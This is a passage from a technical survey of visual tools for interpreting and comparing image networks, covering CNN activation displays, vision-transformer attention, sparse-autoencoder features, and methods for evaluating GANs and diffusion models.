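A mixed cluster contains neurons whose top patches come from different classes. That is normal in early layers, where cars and trucks share parts such as wheels, but the last layers must distinguish the classes. In the narrowest network, one neuron in a cluster of truck detectors had a car as its top patch. Its average activations for cars and trucks were similar, so it did little to separate them.

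The positive weights in the deep network leave ReLU, the function that replaces negative totals with zero, with no effect. The activations entering these layers are never negative, so with positive weights the totals aren't either. Each layer then only multiplies and adds, so consecutive layers can be combined into one. For example, doubling an input and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. The expert concluded that some layers were redundant. This would explain why the extra depth did not help, but not why the error rose by 3.4 percentage points. The expert suggested that redundant layers may also make learning harder.

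The widest network's loss was 0.04 on the training images and 0.51 on the test images, which was enough to show that it was overfitting. CNNVis also showed that the near-duplicates were in the early layers. The expert said this helped identify which layers to narrow, but the paper does not report whether narrowing only those layers reduced the error.

In another case, training stalled after an expert replaced the network's final activation function and loss function. The expert first coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing. Below the top two layers the lines were barely visible, so those weights had almost stopped changing. Colouring the lines by the weights themselves showed that the great majority were negative. The activation tables then showed clusters of neurons that output zero for every class, and the share of these neurons grew from layer to layer.

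Non-negative inputs multiplied by mostly negative weights give mostly negative totals, which ReLU turns into zeros. Like dead filters, these neurons could not recover. The expert added batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's totals across a mini-batch before ReLU. If the totals for three images are −5, −3 and −1, subtracting their mean gives −2, 0 and 2, so the neuron can respond to one of the images again.

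The repaired network had an error of 9.43%, lower than the base network's. That comparison doesn't measure the value of the diagnosis, because batch normalisation often improves networks that train properly too. The expert gave better evidence of its value, saying they had spent a long time printing out debugging information for the same fault and had given up.

### What class averages hide in early layers

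Pezzotti and colleagues, who developed DeepEyes, object that grouping neurons by class is uninformative in early layers, because networks separate the classes only in layers near the output. They give the example of a filter that detects round shapes and responds to both cats' eyes and the portholes of rockets. The filter's average activation for each class links it to cats and rockets but doesn't show that it detects circles.

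Clustering neurons by their average activation per class can also group neurons that detect different things. A filter for vertical edges and one for green patches might both have an average activation of 2 on every class and end up in the same cluster. Similarly, in the CNNVis study, an expert found a colour detector in a cluster of stripe detectors and dragged it to a more suitable one. The matching image patches are therefore stronger evidence of duplicate neurons in the widest network than the matching class averages.

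CNNVis requires long preprocessing and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, can only analyze a snapshot of a network. All their experts wanted it to work during training.

### A graph of the features behind one class

CNNVis averages activations over whole classes and draws the network's connections. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) instead draw a separate graph for each class, built from the features that its images activate. They applied it to InceptionV1, a CNN with 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million images. They note that CNNVis did not scale to data sets with many classes.

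For each image, Summit records the highest activation of every filter and keeps the few most strongly activated filters in each layer. It then counts how many images of the class have each filter on that list. To find the connections, it calculates how much each filter in one layer contributes to each filter in the next, and records the five largest contributions. A version of PageRank, an algorithm for finding the important nodes in a network, selects the part of the graph to display.

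The graph for tench, a kind of fish, shows an unexpected feature that seems to detect hands holding a fish. Features for scales, people and fish in earlier layers feed into it. The network probably learned this association because anglers often pose with their catch. It classifies tench accurately, so a list of errors would not have revealed the feature.

The graph shows which features tend to be active together with large contributions, but Summit does not test whether the prediction depends on them. A developer could test this by covering the hands in some photographs and checking whether the probability of "tench" falls. Summit keeps only the largest contributions, so it omits features that suppress others, which CNNVis draws in red. Summit also illustrates its nodes partly with synthesised images, which most layers of this network process differently from photographs.

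### What attention displays show

In a vision transformer, the connections between patches change with every image. Each attention computation, or head, turns every patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. A patch's attention weights depend on how well its query matches the other patches' keys:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where the rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, and d is their length. Suppose a patch has the query (2, 0) and there are two keys, (2, 0) and (0, 2). The products are 4 and 0. Dividing by √2 and applying softmax gives weights of about 94% and 6%.

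*AttentionViz* (2023) presents a tool that projects the queries and keys from many images into one map, so that queries tend to appear near the keys they match. Users can view one head or all of them at once. Some heads in a vision transformer grouped patches by hue and others by brightness. Since the map is a projection, users should check a suspected pattern against the weights.

A display of weights does not show which heads matter to the prediction. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) remove one head at a time by setting its attention weights to zero. They then measure the change in the final probabilities and in the output of the head's own layer. Their main example is a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

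The two measures can give different results. One head in the second layer makes every patch attend to the patch directly above it. Removing that head changed the layer's output considerably on every kind of image but hardly affected the predictions, because a head in the third layer does much the same thing.

Heads with similar patterns can also differ in importance. In one first-layer head, every patch attends almost entirely to itself. When Li and colleagues removed this head, the correct answer for a photograph of a macaw dropped out of the model's top five. Two other heads with the same general pattern mattered much less. Their weights were weaker and varied more from image to image, differences a user could easily overlook in a single heat map.

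Li and colleagues also measured how far attention reaches. For each patch, they averaged the attention weights on patches one step away, two steps away and so on. In the early layers, some heads concentrated on the nearest patches while others spread their attention over the whole image. In the later layers, all the heads spread it widely. They also clustered the attention patterns into 13 types. Those in early layers mostly followed fixed rules, such as attending to the patch above, while those in later layers depended on what the image showed.

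Even a complete display of the weights leaves out the values, which are the information the patches pass on. A head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If one patch has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5. The second patch contributes more than five times as much, although it looks nearly irrelevant in the display.

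Similar tools are being built for other architectures. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) presents one for Mamba, a family of models that process image patches in sequence.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

To find out what information passes between layers, an analyst has to interpret the activation vectors. Interpreting them one neuron at a time often works poorly, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons.

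A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions from the activations alone. Unlike a concept activation vector, it does not need example pictures of a concept. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild the vector as x̂:

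z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, and the setting λ controls how heavily.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. A dictionary with one feature per neuron can rebuild this vector exactly, with a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7. If the dictionary also contains a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone can rebuild the vector with an activation of 5, so the penalty favours it. If this combination of activations occurs whenever the image contains stripes, the feature may be a stripe detector. But the formula doesn't measure whether humans can understand a feature, so people still have to work out what each one means.

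### Features at different depths

Olson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, which learned from unlabeled images. They wanted to know whether the features matched broader categories, such as whales, rather than single classes.

To calculate a feature's coverage, the method takes all the ImageNet classes that activate it and finds the smallest category containing them in WordNet, a dictionary organised as a tree. Coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate the feature. If a category contained four classes of whale and a feature responded to three of them, its coverage would be 0.75. A single unrelated class can lower the score sharply. If the feature also responded to guitars, the smallest shared category might contain all 1,000 classes, and coverage would fall to 0.004.

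Olson and colleagues found little feature activity in the early layers. At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features each perfectly matched a category of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays.

| Units examined, all layers | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
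| DINOv2's own neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

The random directions are an important control, because a few of half a million candidates will match a category by luck. The autoencoders produced about 80 times as many matches as the random directions. There were fewer original neurons to test, but at the autoencoders' rate they would still have produced about 60 matches. Only about one in 1,000 autoencoder features, 479 in total, matched a category. Most of the others may represent textures, parts or scenes that WordNet does not list, or nothing that a person could name.

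The rewritten vectors kept most of the information needed to classify ordinary photographs. A simple classifier was 83.8% accurate using the features and 83.2% using the original vectors. But on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images, it was only 66.3% accurate using the features, compared with 75.2% using the original vectors, so the features can omit information needed to classify unfamiliar images.

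### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Separate autoencoders for each layer don't show how one layer's features affect the next. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which learns features together with their effects on later layers. The transcoder turns the input of each feed-forward network in the transformer into sparse features, then uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to reproduce that network's output. The learned weights therefore give a direct estimate of how strongly one feature affects another.

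Chen and colleagues use these weights to build two kinds of graph, which they call concept circuits. An instance circuit shows the features that contributed to one prediction. For a photograph of a school bus, it runs from colours and grid textures through wheels and windows to vehicles and finally "school bus".

A global circuit describes how the model generally behaves. Two features can have a large weight between them but almost never be active together, so the program multiplies each weight by the fraction of cases in which both are active. A weight of 0.8 between features that coincide 1% of the time becomes 0.008, while a weight of 0.2 between features that coincide 20% of the time becomes 0.04.

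Chen and colleagues checked the global circuits on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the activations of the ten most strongly connected features with their averages, which removes the information those features carry about the image.

| Model | Accuracy before | Random features removed | Ten top features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

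Choosing features by the weights alone, or by how often they coincided, reduced accuracy less. In CLIP, accuracy fell to 0.48 and 0.50, respectively. The combined measure was therefore better at finding features the model relied on. The random control is fairly easy to beat, because a random feature may seldom be active on images of the class in question.

### Graffiti and bird feeders

Chen and colleagues use the same two quantities to search for spurious correlations. For each class, they look for features that have a large weight towards the class but are rarely active together with it, reasoning that a model should not rely heavily on something that seldom accompanies the object. In the transformer trained on ImageNet, they found "graffiti" for the class "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird". Both match shortcuts that other researchers had found by inspecting features by hand.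 This supports the method, but two known examples do not show how often it raises false alarms.

The rule misses shortcuts that nearly always accompany the object. If every cat in the images is black, black fur is both influential and common, so the method would class it as a genuine feature of cats. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring how often features coincide on images from three collections, but the risk remains if all three contain the same correlation. The rule could also flag a legitimate but rare feature, such as a part of a bird that photographs seldom show.

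They also tried to correct the background shortcut in Waterbirds without retraining the model. They traced the circuits for images with water and with land, assumed that the features common to both described the birds, and removed the rest.

| What was removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random highly active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Background features found with a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
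| Background features found with the transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

This random control is stricter than the one on ImageNet because it uses features that are active on the images, and removing them made the shortcut worse. But the comparison covers only two of the four combinations of bird and background. If the edit also made the model more likely to answer "waterbird" in general, accuracy would rise for waterbirds on land and fall for landbirds on water, but the results don't include the second group. The fall from 0.98 to 0.95 for landbirds on land suggests any such shift was small.

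Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to inspect the features to name them and that the graphs do not fully capture cause and effect. The transcoder also reproduces the feed-forward networks and reflects attention only indirectly. A circuit can show that a wheel feature contributes to a bus feature, but it shows little about how attention combined the wheel's patch with the bus's other patches.

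### Can a description predict a feature's activity?

Researchers usually label a feature, for example as "graffiti", by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) test whether such labels predict a feature's activity on other images. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a vision-language model captions each patch. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and infers what the feature detects. It then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on ten more images, five of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

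Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and data set, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the original vectors. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that people can understand the features. Other common quality measures did not correlate strongly with the score either, so developers cannot safely substitute them for it.

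As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, and the score in one setting fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model was evidently using the captions. In a survey with 16 participants, scores based on people's predictions correlated with the language model's scores at 0.62 across 14 images. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, and the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water". Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a caption may omit the detail that a feature detects.

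### Blurring a region or switching off a feature

Even an accurate description of a feature does not show that the classifier needs it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares two ways to test whether it does, using a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to detect parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 image patches that most activated each one.

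Blurring the area around those patches changed 22.0% of the predictions, compared with 4.5% for random areas of the same images. Switching off the feature inside the network changed no predictions, even when Sharma switched it off at every position in the image.

Blurring an area also removes details that other features detect, so it shows that the region matters without showing that the feature does. The random areas are also a weak control, since some may contain mostly sky. The other result is equally limited, because a classifier can have more evidence than it needs. If ten features each add 1 to the correct class's score and that class leads by 5, removing any one feature leaves the prediction unchanged. Sharma suggests removing related features in groups.

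Not all of the eight features were clearly tied to a single concept either. One that mostly responded to landing gear also responded to engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. It might represent landing gear, that part of a 737, or the 737 itself.

### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

Two features can respond to the same spots on the same birds even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The images that activate each feature most strongly would then look alike. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) address this kind of ambiguity in *From Activation to Intervention* by changing a feature and generating an image of the result.

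To edit feature k, the program changes a patch's vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) zₖ wₖ

where zₖ is the feature's activation and wₖ is its direction in the decoder. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. A separate network then turns the edited vectors into a picture. One feature's top images showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also flying or had prominent tails. Strengthening the feature turned the tail feathers white, which suggested that it represented their colour.

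To test whether these pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature, then asked it which of two new images activated the feature more. Guessing would score 50%. The results below are for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
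| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding the edited pictures to images with high and low activation improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of data set and image model. Adding low-activation images to high-activation images had helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. A tool that shows only top-activating patches could therefore become more informative just by also showing some similar images that do not activate the feature.

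The edited pictures can also mislead. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the image model, features of individual patches had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which the program edits through several patch features at once. A display could run the same check and warn the user when an edited picture fails it.

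## Comparing classifiers and image generators

Developers often have several trained networks to choose from, and accuracy alone may not show which is best. Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. If they fail on the same 100, the choice between them matters little. If they share only 40 errors, each correctly labels 60 photographs that the other gets wrong, and the better choice depends on what those photographs show.

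The disagreements also provide a simple test of whether one classifier is better. Suppose classifier A alone is wrong on 15 photographs and classifier B alone is wrong on five. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. Photographs that both classifiers get right or both get wrong do not affect the test.

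### Thirteen classifiers in one display

*VAC-CNN* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for people with a basic knowledge of machine learning who need to choose a CNN. The system tests 13 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and several versions of ResNet, on 50,000 validation photographs. The opening display plots each network's accuracy against its complexity and breaks accuracy down by eight broad categories, such as animals. It also highlights individual classes on which the networks differ most.

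Each network has its own map of the 1,000 classes, with classes that the network tends to confuse placed close together. To measure the distance between crayfish and lobsters, for instance, the program averages the probability of "lobster" over all crayfish photographs and subtracts it from 1. It then does the same with the probability of "crayfish" over all lobster photographs, and averages the two results. If the average lobster probability for crayfish photographs is 0.2 and the average crayfish probability for lobster photographs is 0.4, the distance is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. The program draws the map from these distances with t-SNE.

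After the user picks some networks and a class, a sortable table shows how each network classified a chosen photograph, along with that network's saliency map. Users can choose among five saliency methods, including Grad-CAM. Contour lines on the maps mark levels of importance. A second table shows how similar the networks' maps are, calculated by default from the differences between their values at each position.

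In the first demonstration, a student of animal behaviour compares how well seven networks recognise crayfish. AlexNet recognises 14% of them, a small ShuffleNet 32%, SqueezeNet 36% and MobileNet 48%. Most of the photographs have cluttered backgrounds. Grad-CAM highlights a tiny region for AlexNet and one of the largest regions for ResNet-152, which has the highest accuracy on crayfish. The student concludes that networks that focus on a small region do badly on cluttered images.

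The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the gap between ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet is two photographs. The size of the highlighted region also depends on the network's design. AlexNet's last convolutional maps measure 13 by 13 and ResNet's 7 by 7, so if Grad-CAM uses those layers, one highlighted cell covers more than three times as much of the image in ResNet. A better test would be to paste the crayfish onto plain backgrounds and see whether the gap in accuracy shrinks.

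The second demonstration examines one network, ResNet-152, on flamingos. The saliency maps highlight the bird even when the network misclassifies it, so they cannot explain the errors. VAC-CNN therefore also plots the colours inside the highlighted region. Two correctly classified flamingos have similar colour plots, while one misclassified as a crane has a different plot. This suggests that the network relies on colour, and the user finds the same pattern in most failures on other birds. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the colour plots are often unconvincing and that users still judge most differences by eye. Recolouring the misclassified flamingo would test whether colour caused the error.

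### Why one score is not enough for generators

An image generator has no single correct output, so developers compare a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones.

The usual score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A program runs both sets through the Inception classifier and collects the feature vectors. It then calculates the average vector of each set, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

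FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

The subscript g stands for generated and r for real, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the variation differs. A lower score is better, and identical statistics give zero.

With only one feature, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Generator A has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 2² + 0² = 4. Generator B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so it scores 0² + 2² = 4. The two generators get the same FID even though A's images are all slightly off and B's are repetitive.

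Generator B has extreme mode dropping, meaning that it omits some kinds of image found in the training data. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) recommends judging generators on both precision, the ability to produce plausible images, and recall, the ability to cover the full variety of the data.

Splitting the score this way helps, but common measures of precision and recall can miss changes in how often each kind of image occurs. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a test that began with 1,000 generated images of each handwritten digit. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. At a share of 90%, about 9,100 of the 10,000 images would be zeros. FID rose as the share grew, but standard precision and recall did not change until the other digits had disappeared completely, because they measure only whether a kind of image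 occurs at all. Even with FID, a developer would still have had to look at the images to learn that the problem was too many zeros.

### Following a failed training run back to its cause

Two generators may also differ because training went wrong in one of them. *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes DGMTracker, which helps experts find where and when the failure occurred. It uses recorded activations, gradients and weights from throughout a network's training.

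1. **Find the moment.** The user looks for a sudden change in the loss curve and clicks on it.
2. **Find the layer.** A diagram of the network shows a small chart in each layer, with the highest, average and lowest activations just before and after that moment.
3. **Find the neurons.** The user opens a layer to see individual activations or weights as lines over time. There may be millions, so the program draws a sample that thins out crowded areas and keeps unusual lines.
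4. **Trace the influence.** For a selected neuron, the program estimates how much the neurons in neighbouring layers contributed to its output.

One expert was training a variational autoencoder (VAE) whose loss repeatedly stopped being a valid number after 10,000 to 30,000 steps, depending on the random starting weights. A VAE's encoder turns an image into the means and variances of a set of bell curves. The program then draws a random number from each curve, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers.

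In the recorded run, this happened at step 24,397, shortly after a spike at step 24,384. The diagram showed a jump in activations in a layer that draws random numbers. The expert traced the jump to the layer that calculates the logarithm of the variance, where all the sudden changes came from a single training image with a very green background.

The expert replaced that image and retrained the network, but it failed again at around step 300,000, this time because of an image of an aeroplane against a blue sky. Images with extreme colours evidently triggered the failure, but the underlying weakness was in how the network calculated variance. It raised *e* to the power of the layer's output, y, so an output of 10 produced a variance of about 22,000. The expert switched to log(1 + eʸ), which gives about 10 for the same output, and the failure did not recur.

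This is strong evidence for the diagnosis because the expert tested two explanations by changing something and retraining, and found the first incomplete. But Liu and colleagues do not report how many times they trained the repaired network. Replacing one image had already postponed the failure by hundreds of thousands of steps, so a single successful run could have been luck. The formula makes that less likely because it removes the explosive growth for every image.

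### The contest between generator and discriminator

Another expert used DGMTracker to study why GANs are hard to train. With the loss function from the original GAN paper, training stalled within a few steps. By step 8, the gradients had vanished even in the discriminator's last layer. The discriminator was putting the probability that an image was real close to 0 for generated images and close to 1 for real ones.

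Such a confident discriminator leaves both networks with almost nothing to learn from. If D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated image being real, this loss trains the generator to reduce log(1 − D). The gradient of that expression with respect to the discriminator's final score, before the score becomes a probability, has size D. It is 0.5 when D = 0.5 but only 0.001 when D = 0.001. Developers usually prefer to train the generator to increase log D instead, because that gradient has size 1 − D, which is 0.999 when D = 0.001.

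The expert also investigated why a variant called the Wasserstein GAN becomes unstable with Adam, a common method for updating weights. Adam follows a running average of past gradients. If the old average counts for 90% of the new one, an average of 1 followed by a gradient of −2 becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the update keeps its direction even though the gradient has reversed. DGMTracker showed many such mismatches with Adam after a sudden change in the gradients, and almost none with RMSprop, which does not use this average.

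This is weaker evidence than the VAE repair. Any method that averages past gradients will sometimes produce mismatches, even in networks that train well. The plots show mismatches around the instability, but not how much of the instability they caused.

*GANViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) evaluates the generator and the discriminator separately and lets experts compare the evidence. *GAN Lab* (2018) describes one GANViz view as a t-SNE map of real and generated images at a chosen point in training. Examining both networks is important because the discriminator's accuracy is ambiguous. If it drops to 50%, the generated images may have become indistinguishable from real ones, or the discriminator may have become worse at its job. Looking at the images it gets wrong can distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues tried GANViz in case studies on two data sets and describe the insights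 as potentially useful for improving GANs.

When a developer stops training can also affect a comparison. *Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training* describes GAN training as moving from fitting the data to collapse, when variety disappears. A GAN that looks worse than another may just have trained for too long. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (2024) objects that most analysis of generators happens after training, when the computing time has already been used. It calls for tools that track how the data's representation changes during training, so that developers can correct biases early.

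### Comparing directions in latent spaces

A generator's latent space is the set of lists of numbers it can turn into images. Neighbouring points usually produce similar images, and moving in one direction may add a smile or change the lighting. Latent Space Cartography is a visual analytics system for mapping these spaces. According to *LatentFlow* (2026), experts use it to define directions that correspond to meaningful changes in the data and to compare how items vary along them. *UnProjection* (2021) adds that the system measures a direction's uncertainty and can compare several directions.

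A common way to find a direction in a latent space is to subtract the average of one group of images from the average of another. If faces with a smile average (2, 1) in a two-dimensional latent space and faces without one average (0, 1), the smile direction is (2, 0). Adding it to the point for a serious face should produce a smiling version. With only ten faces in each group, both averages could easily shift if the user picked different faces, so the direction needs a measure of uncertainty. Even a precise direction can be wrong if the groups differ in other ways. If most of the smiling faces belong to women, moving along the direction may also make a face look more feminine, just as lawn pictures with dogs in them distort a concept activation vector for grass.

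Comparing the latent spaces of two generators is harder because their coordinates have no shared meaning. The first coordinate might control hair in one model and lighting in the other. A developer can instead compare relationships within each space. Suppose the cosine similarity between the "smile" and "woman" directions is 0.1 in one generator and 0.6 in another. The second generator probably associates smiling with women more strongly, which the developer can check by adding smiles to men's faces in both generators and comparing the results.

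*Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (2022) presents a visual analytics approach to assessing whether a GAN is disentangled, meaning that users can control one property, such as age, without changing others. The display relates positions in the latent space to attribute scores for the generated images. It can also expose biases the GAN has learned from its data.

### Finding the objects a generator leaves out

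A gallery of generated images doesn't show which objects a GAN fails to draw. To find them, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, ran 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images through a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They then used a bar chart to compare how much of the image area each kind of object occupies in each set.

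They also used the FID formula to summarise the differences, replacing Inception's features with pixel counts for each object. The table compares three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs.

| Generator | Distance from real bedrooms | Examples of objects drawn too rarely |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps |
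| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |

The charts are more useful than the distances for deciding what to fix. The distance formula also gives large objects more influence because it squares differences in area. If beds cover 5 percentage points less of the average image than they should, they add 25 to the first term, while lamps that should cover 1% of the image but are missing add only 1.

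An object might be missing from the counts because the generator never draws it or draws it too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing the object and searched for the closest image the GAN could make. Searching the whole generator was too difficult, so they left out its early layers and searched for activations to feed into the later ones. Any image the full generator can produce comes from some set of activations at that point, so if the later layers cannot draw the object, the full generator cannot either.

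The GAN omitted large human figures and fences altogether from its reconstructions of churches. It filled the space as if nobody were there, rather than drawing distorted people. This explains how a generator can leave out difficult objects and still produce pictures that look good.

A failed search does not prove that the image is impossible, since the search may have missed a solution. Bau and colleagues tested their method on 100 images generated by the GAN, for which a perfect solution existed, and it reconstructed them almost perfectly. Real photographs are harder to reconstruct, and the search stays close to activations that the early layers tend to produce. The omissions are therefore good evidence of what the GAN does not normally generate, but not strict proof of what its later layers cannot produce.

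A related method, GAN Dissection, starts from objects the generator does draw. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that the method finds units whose activation maps overlap with an object in the image, such as trees, then switches them off and on to see whether the trees disappear and appear. *On the Units of GANs* reports that, averaged over 1,000 random images, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller. A developer could use the method to check whether two generators rely on a few units or many to draw the same object.

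### Telltale patterns in generated images

*ASAP* looks for details that distinguish generated images from real ones. The user chooses a generator and a subject, such as Progressive GAN and horses. The data set has 30,000 real and 30,000 generated images for this pair. The program passes each image through CLIP, removes information about written text, and condenses the rest into 16 numbers. It trains these numbers to separate real images from generated ones.

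For each of the 16 numbers, a heat map marks the parts of the image that affect it most. The program also calculates the number's contribution to the verdict:

cᵢ = vᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ |vⱼwⱼ|

where vᵢ is the number's value for this image and wᵢ is its weight in the detector. Positive contributions push the verdict towards "fake" and negative ones towards "real". If an image had only three numbers, with products of 3, −1 and 1, the contributions would be 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2.

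The main display arranges the images with t-SNE and divides the map into a 30 by 30 grid. A symbol in each cell shows how many of its real and generated images the detector classified correctly. Selecting a cell opens its images, their heat maps and charts of the 16 numbers. A "what-if" button shows the smallest change to the numbers that would reverse the detector's classification.

The demonstrations follow a hypothetical user. In one, two neighbouring cells both contain heads of brown and black horses, but the detector misses many more of the fakes in one cell than in the other. The second of the 16 numbers contributes −0.07 on average in the missed fakes and about 0 in those the detector catches. Its heat maps highlight areas around the eyes, so convincing eyes may help a fake pass as real. The user also finds that some supposedly real horses, which the detector labels as fake, come from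 3D games.

The second demonstration uses 20,000 faces from a latent diffusion model. Sunglasses, microphones and other objects near the face make the detector more likely to accept a fake. The detector also rejects some real photographs because of hair or a blurred background.

The evidence about the horses' eyes is weak. The absolute values of an image's 16 contributions add up to 1, so they average 0.0625, and −0.07 is not unusually large. CLIP divides each image into only 49 patches here, so a highlighted patch around the eye also includes much of the head. To test the explanation, a user could swap the eyes between missed and detected fakes and run the detector again.

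These patterns depend on the detector as much as the generator. If the real photographs were compressed differently from the generated images, the detector could learn to recognise compression. ASAP trains a separate detector for each pair of real and generated collections, so its second number for horses is unrelated to its second number for faces. To compare two generators, a developer would need to train one detector on images of the same subject from both.

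### Changing the prompt and the settings

For text-to-image models, the prompt and the settings can change the output as much as the choice of model. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) is a browser-based tool that shows this for Stable Diffusion. Users choose from 13 prompts and can step through the images as the model removes noise. The tool pairs each prompt with a version that differs by a few words, and plots both series of images as paths in a UMAP projection.

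In one example, both prompts describe a cute bunny, but only one includes the words "pixar character". The two paths separate as the noise disappears. The extra words make the bunny more cartoon-like and its colours more vivid, but its pose stays the same. Lee and colleagues varied the UMAP settings and found little effect on the map's local structure, but the distance between the paths does not reliably measure how different the pictures are.

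Users can also change the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

noise = without + s × (with − without)

Suppose the predictions at one position are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. A scale s of 0 gives 0.2, so the prompt has no effect. A scale of 1 gives 0.3, 7 gives 0.9, and 20 gives 2.2. Part of the difference between two models' images can therefore come from their different default scales.

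Using the same starting noise for both prompts makes it easier to see the effect of the words, but one pair of pictures shows that effect for only one starting point. The pose might change with different noise. Diffusion Explainer lets users try a few alternatives by changing the random seed that determines the noise, but it does not calculate how often a change of wording has a given effect. *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (2024) demonstrates the tool with an imaginary user who learns that studying generated images without their prompts is not enough to work out how an artist's work contributed to them.

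### How many images a comparison needs

Differences between small sets of images are often due to chance. Suppose people appear in 1% of real bedroom photographs. Even a perfect generator would have about a 37% chance of producing no people in 100 images. In 10,000 images, it should produce about 100 with people, so a complete absence would be clear evidence of a fault. A smaller shortfall could still be chance, because two samples of 10,000 from the same source would typically differ by about 14 such images. Counts of 85 and 100 would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference, while 50 and 100 would be convincing.

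Bau and colleagues compared two random sets of 10,000 real bedroom images, using the same charts as for the GANs. The differences, which could only come from sampling, were small. Developers can run the same check on two sets of images from one generator, then see whether the difference between two generators is clearly larger.

As with slices, a search through many groups will turn up some differences by chance, even in large samples. ASAP's grid has up to 900 cells with 16 numbers each, so a user who finds a striking difference should generate new images of the same kind and check whether the difference appears again.

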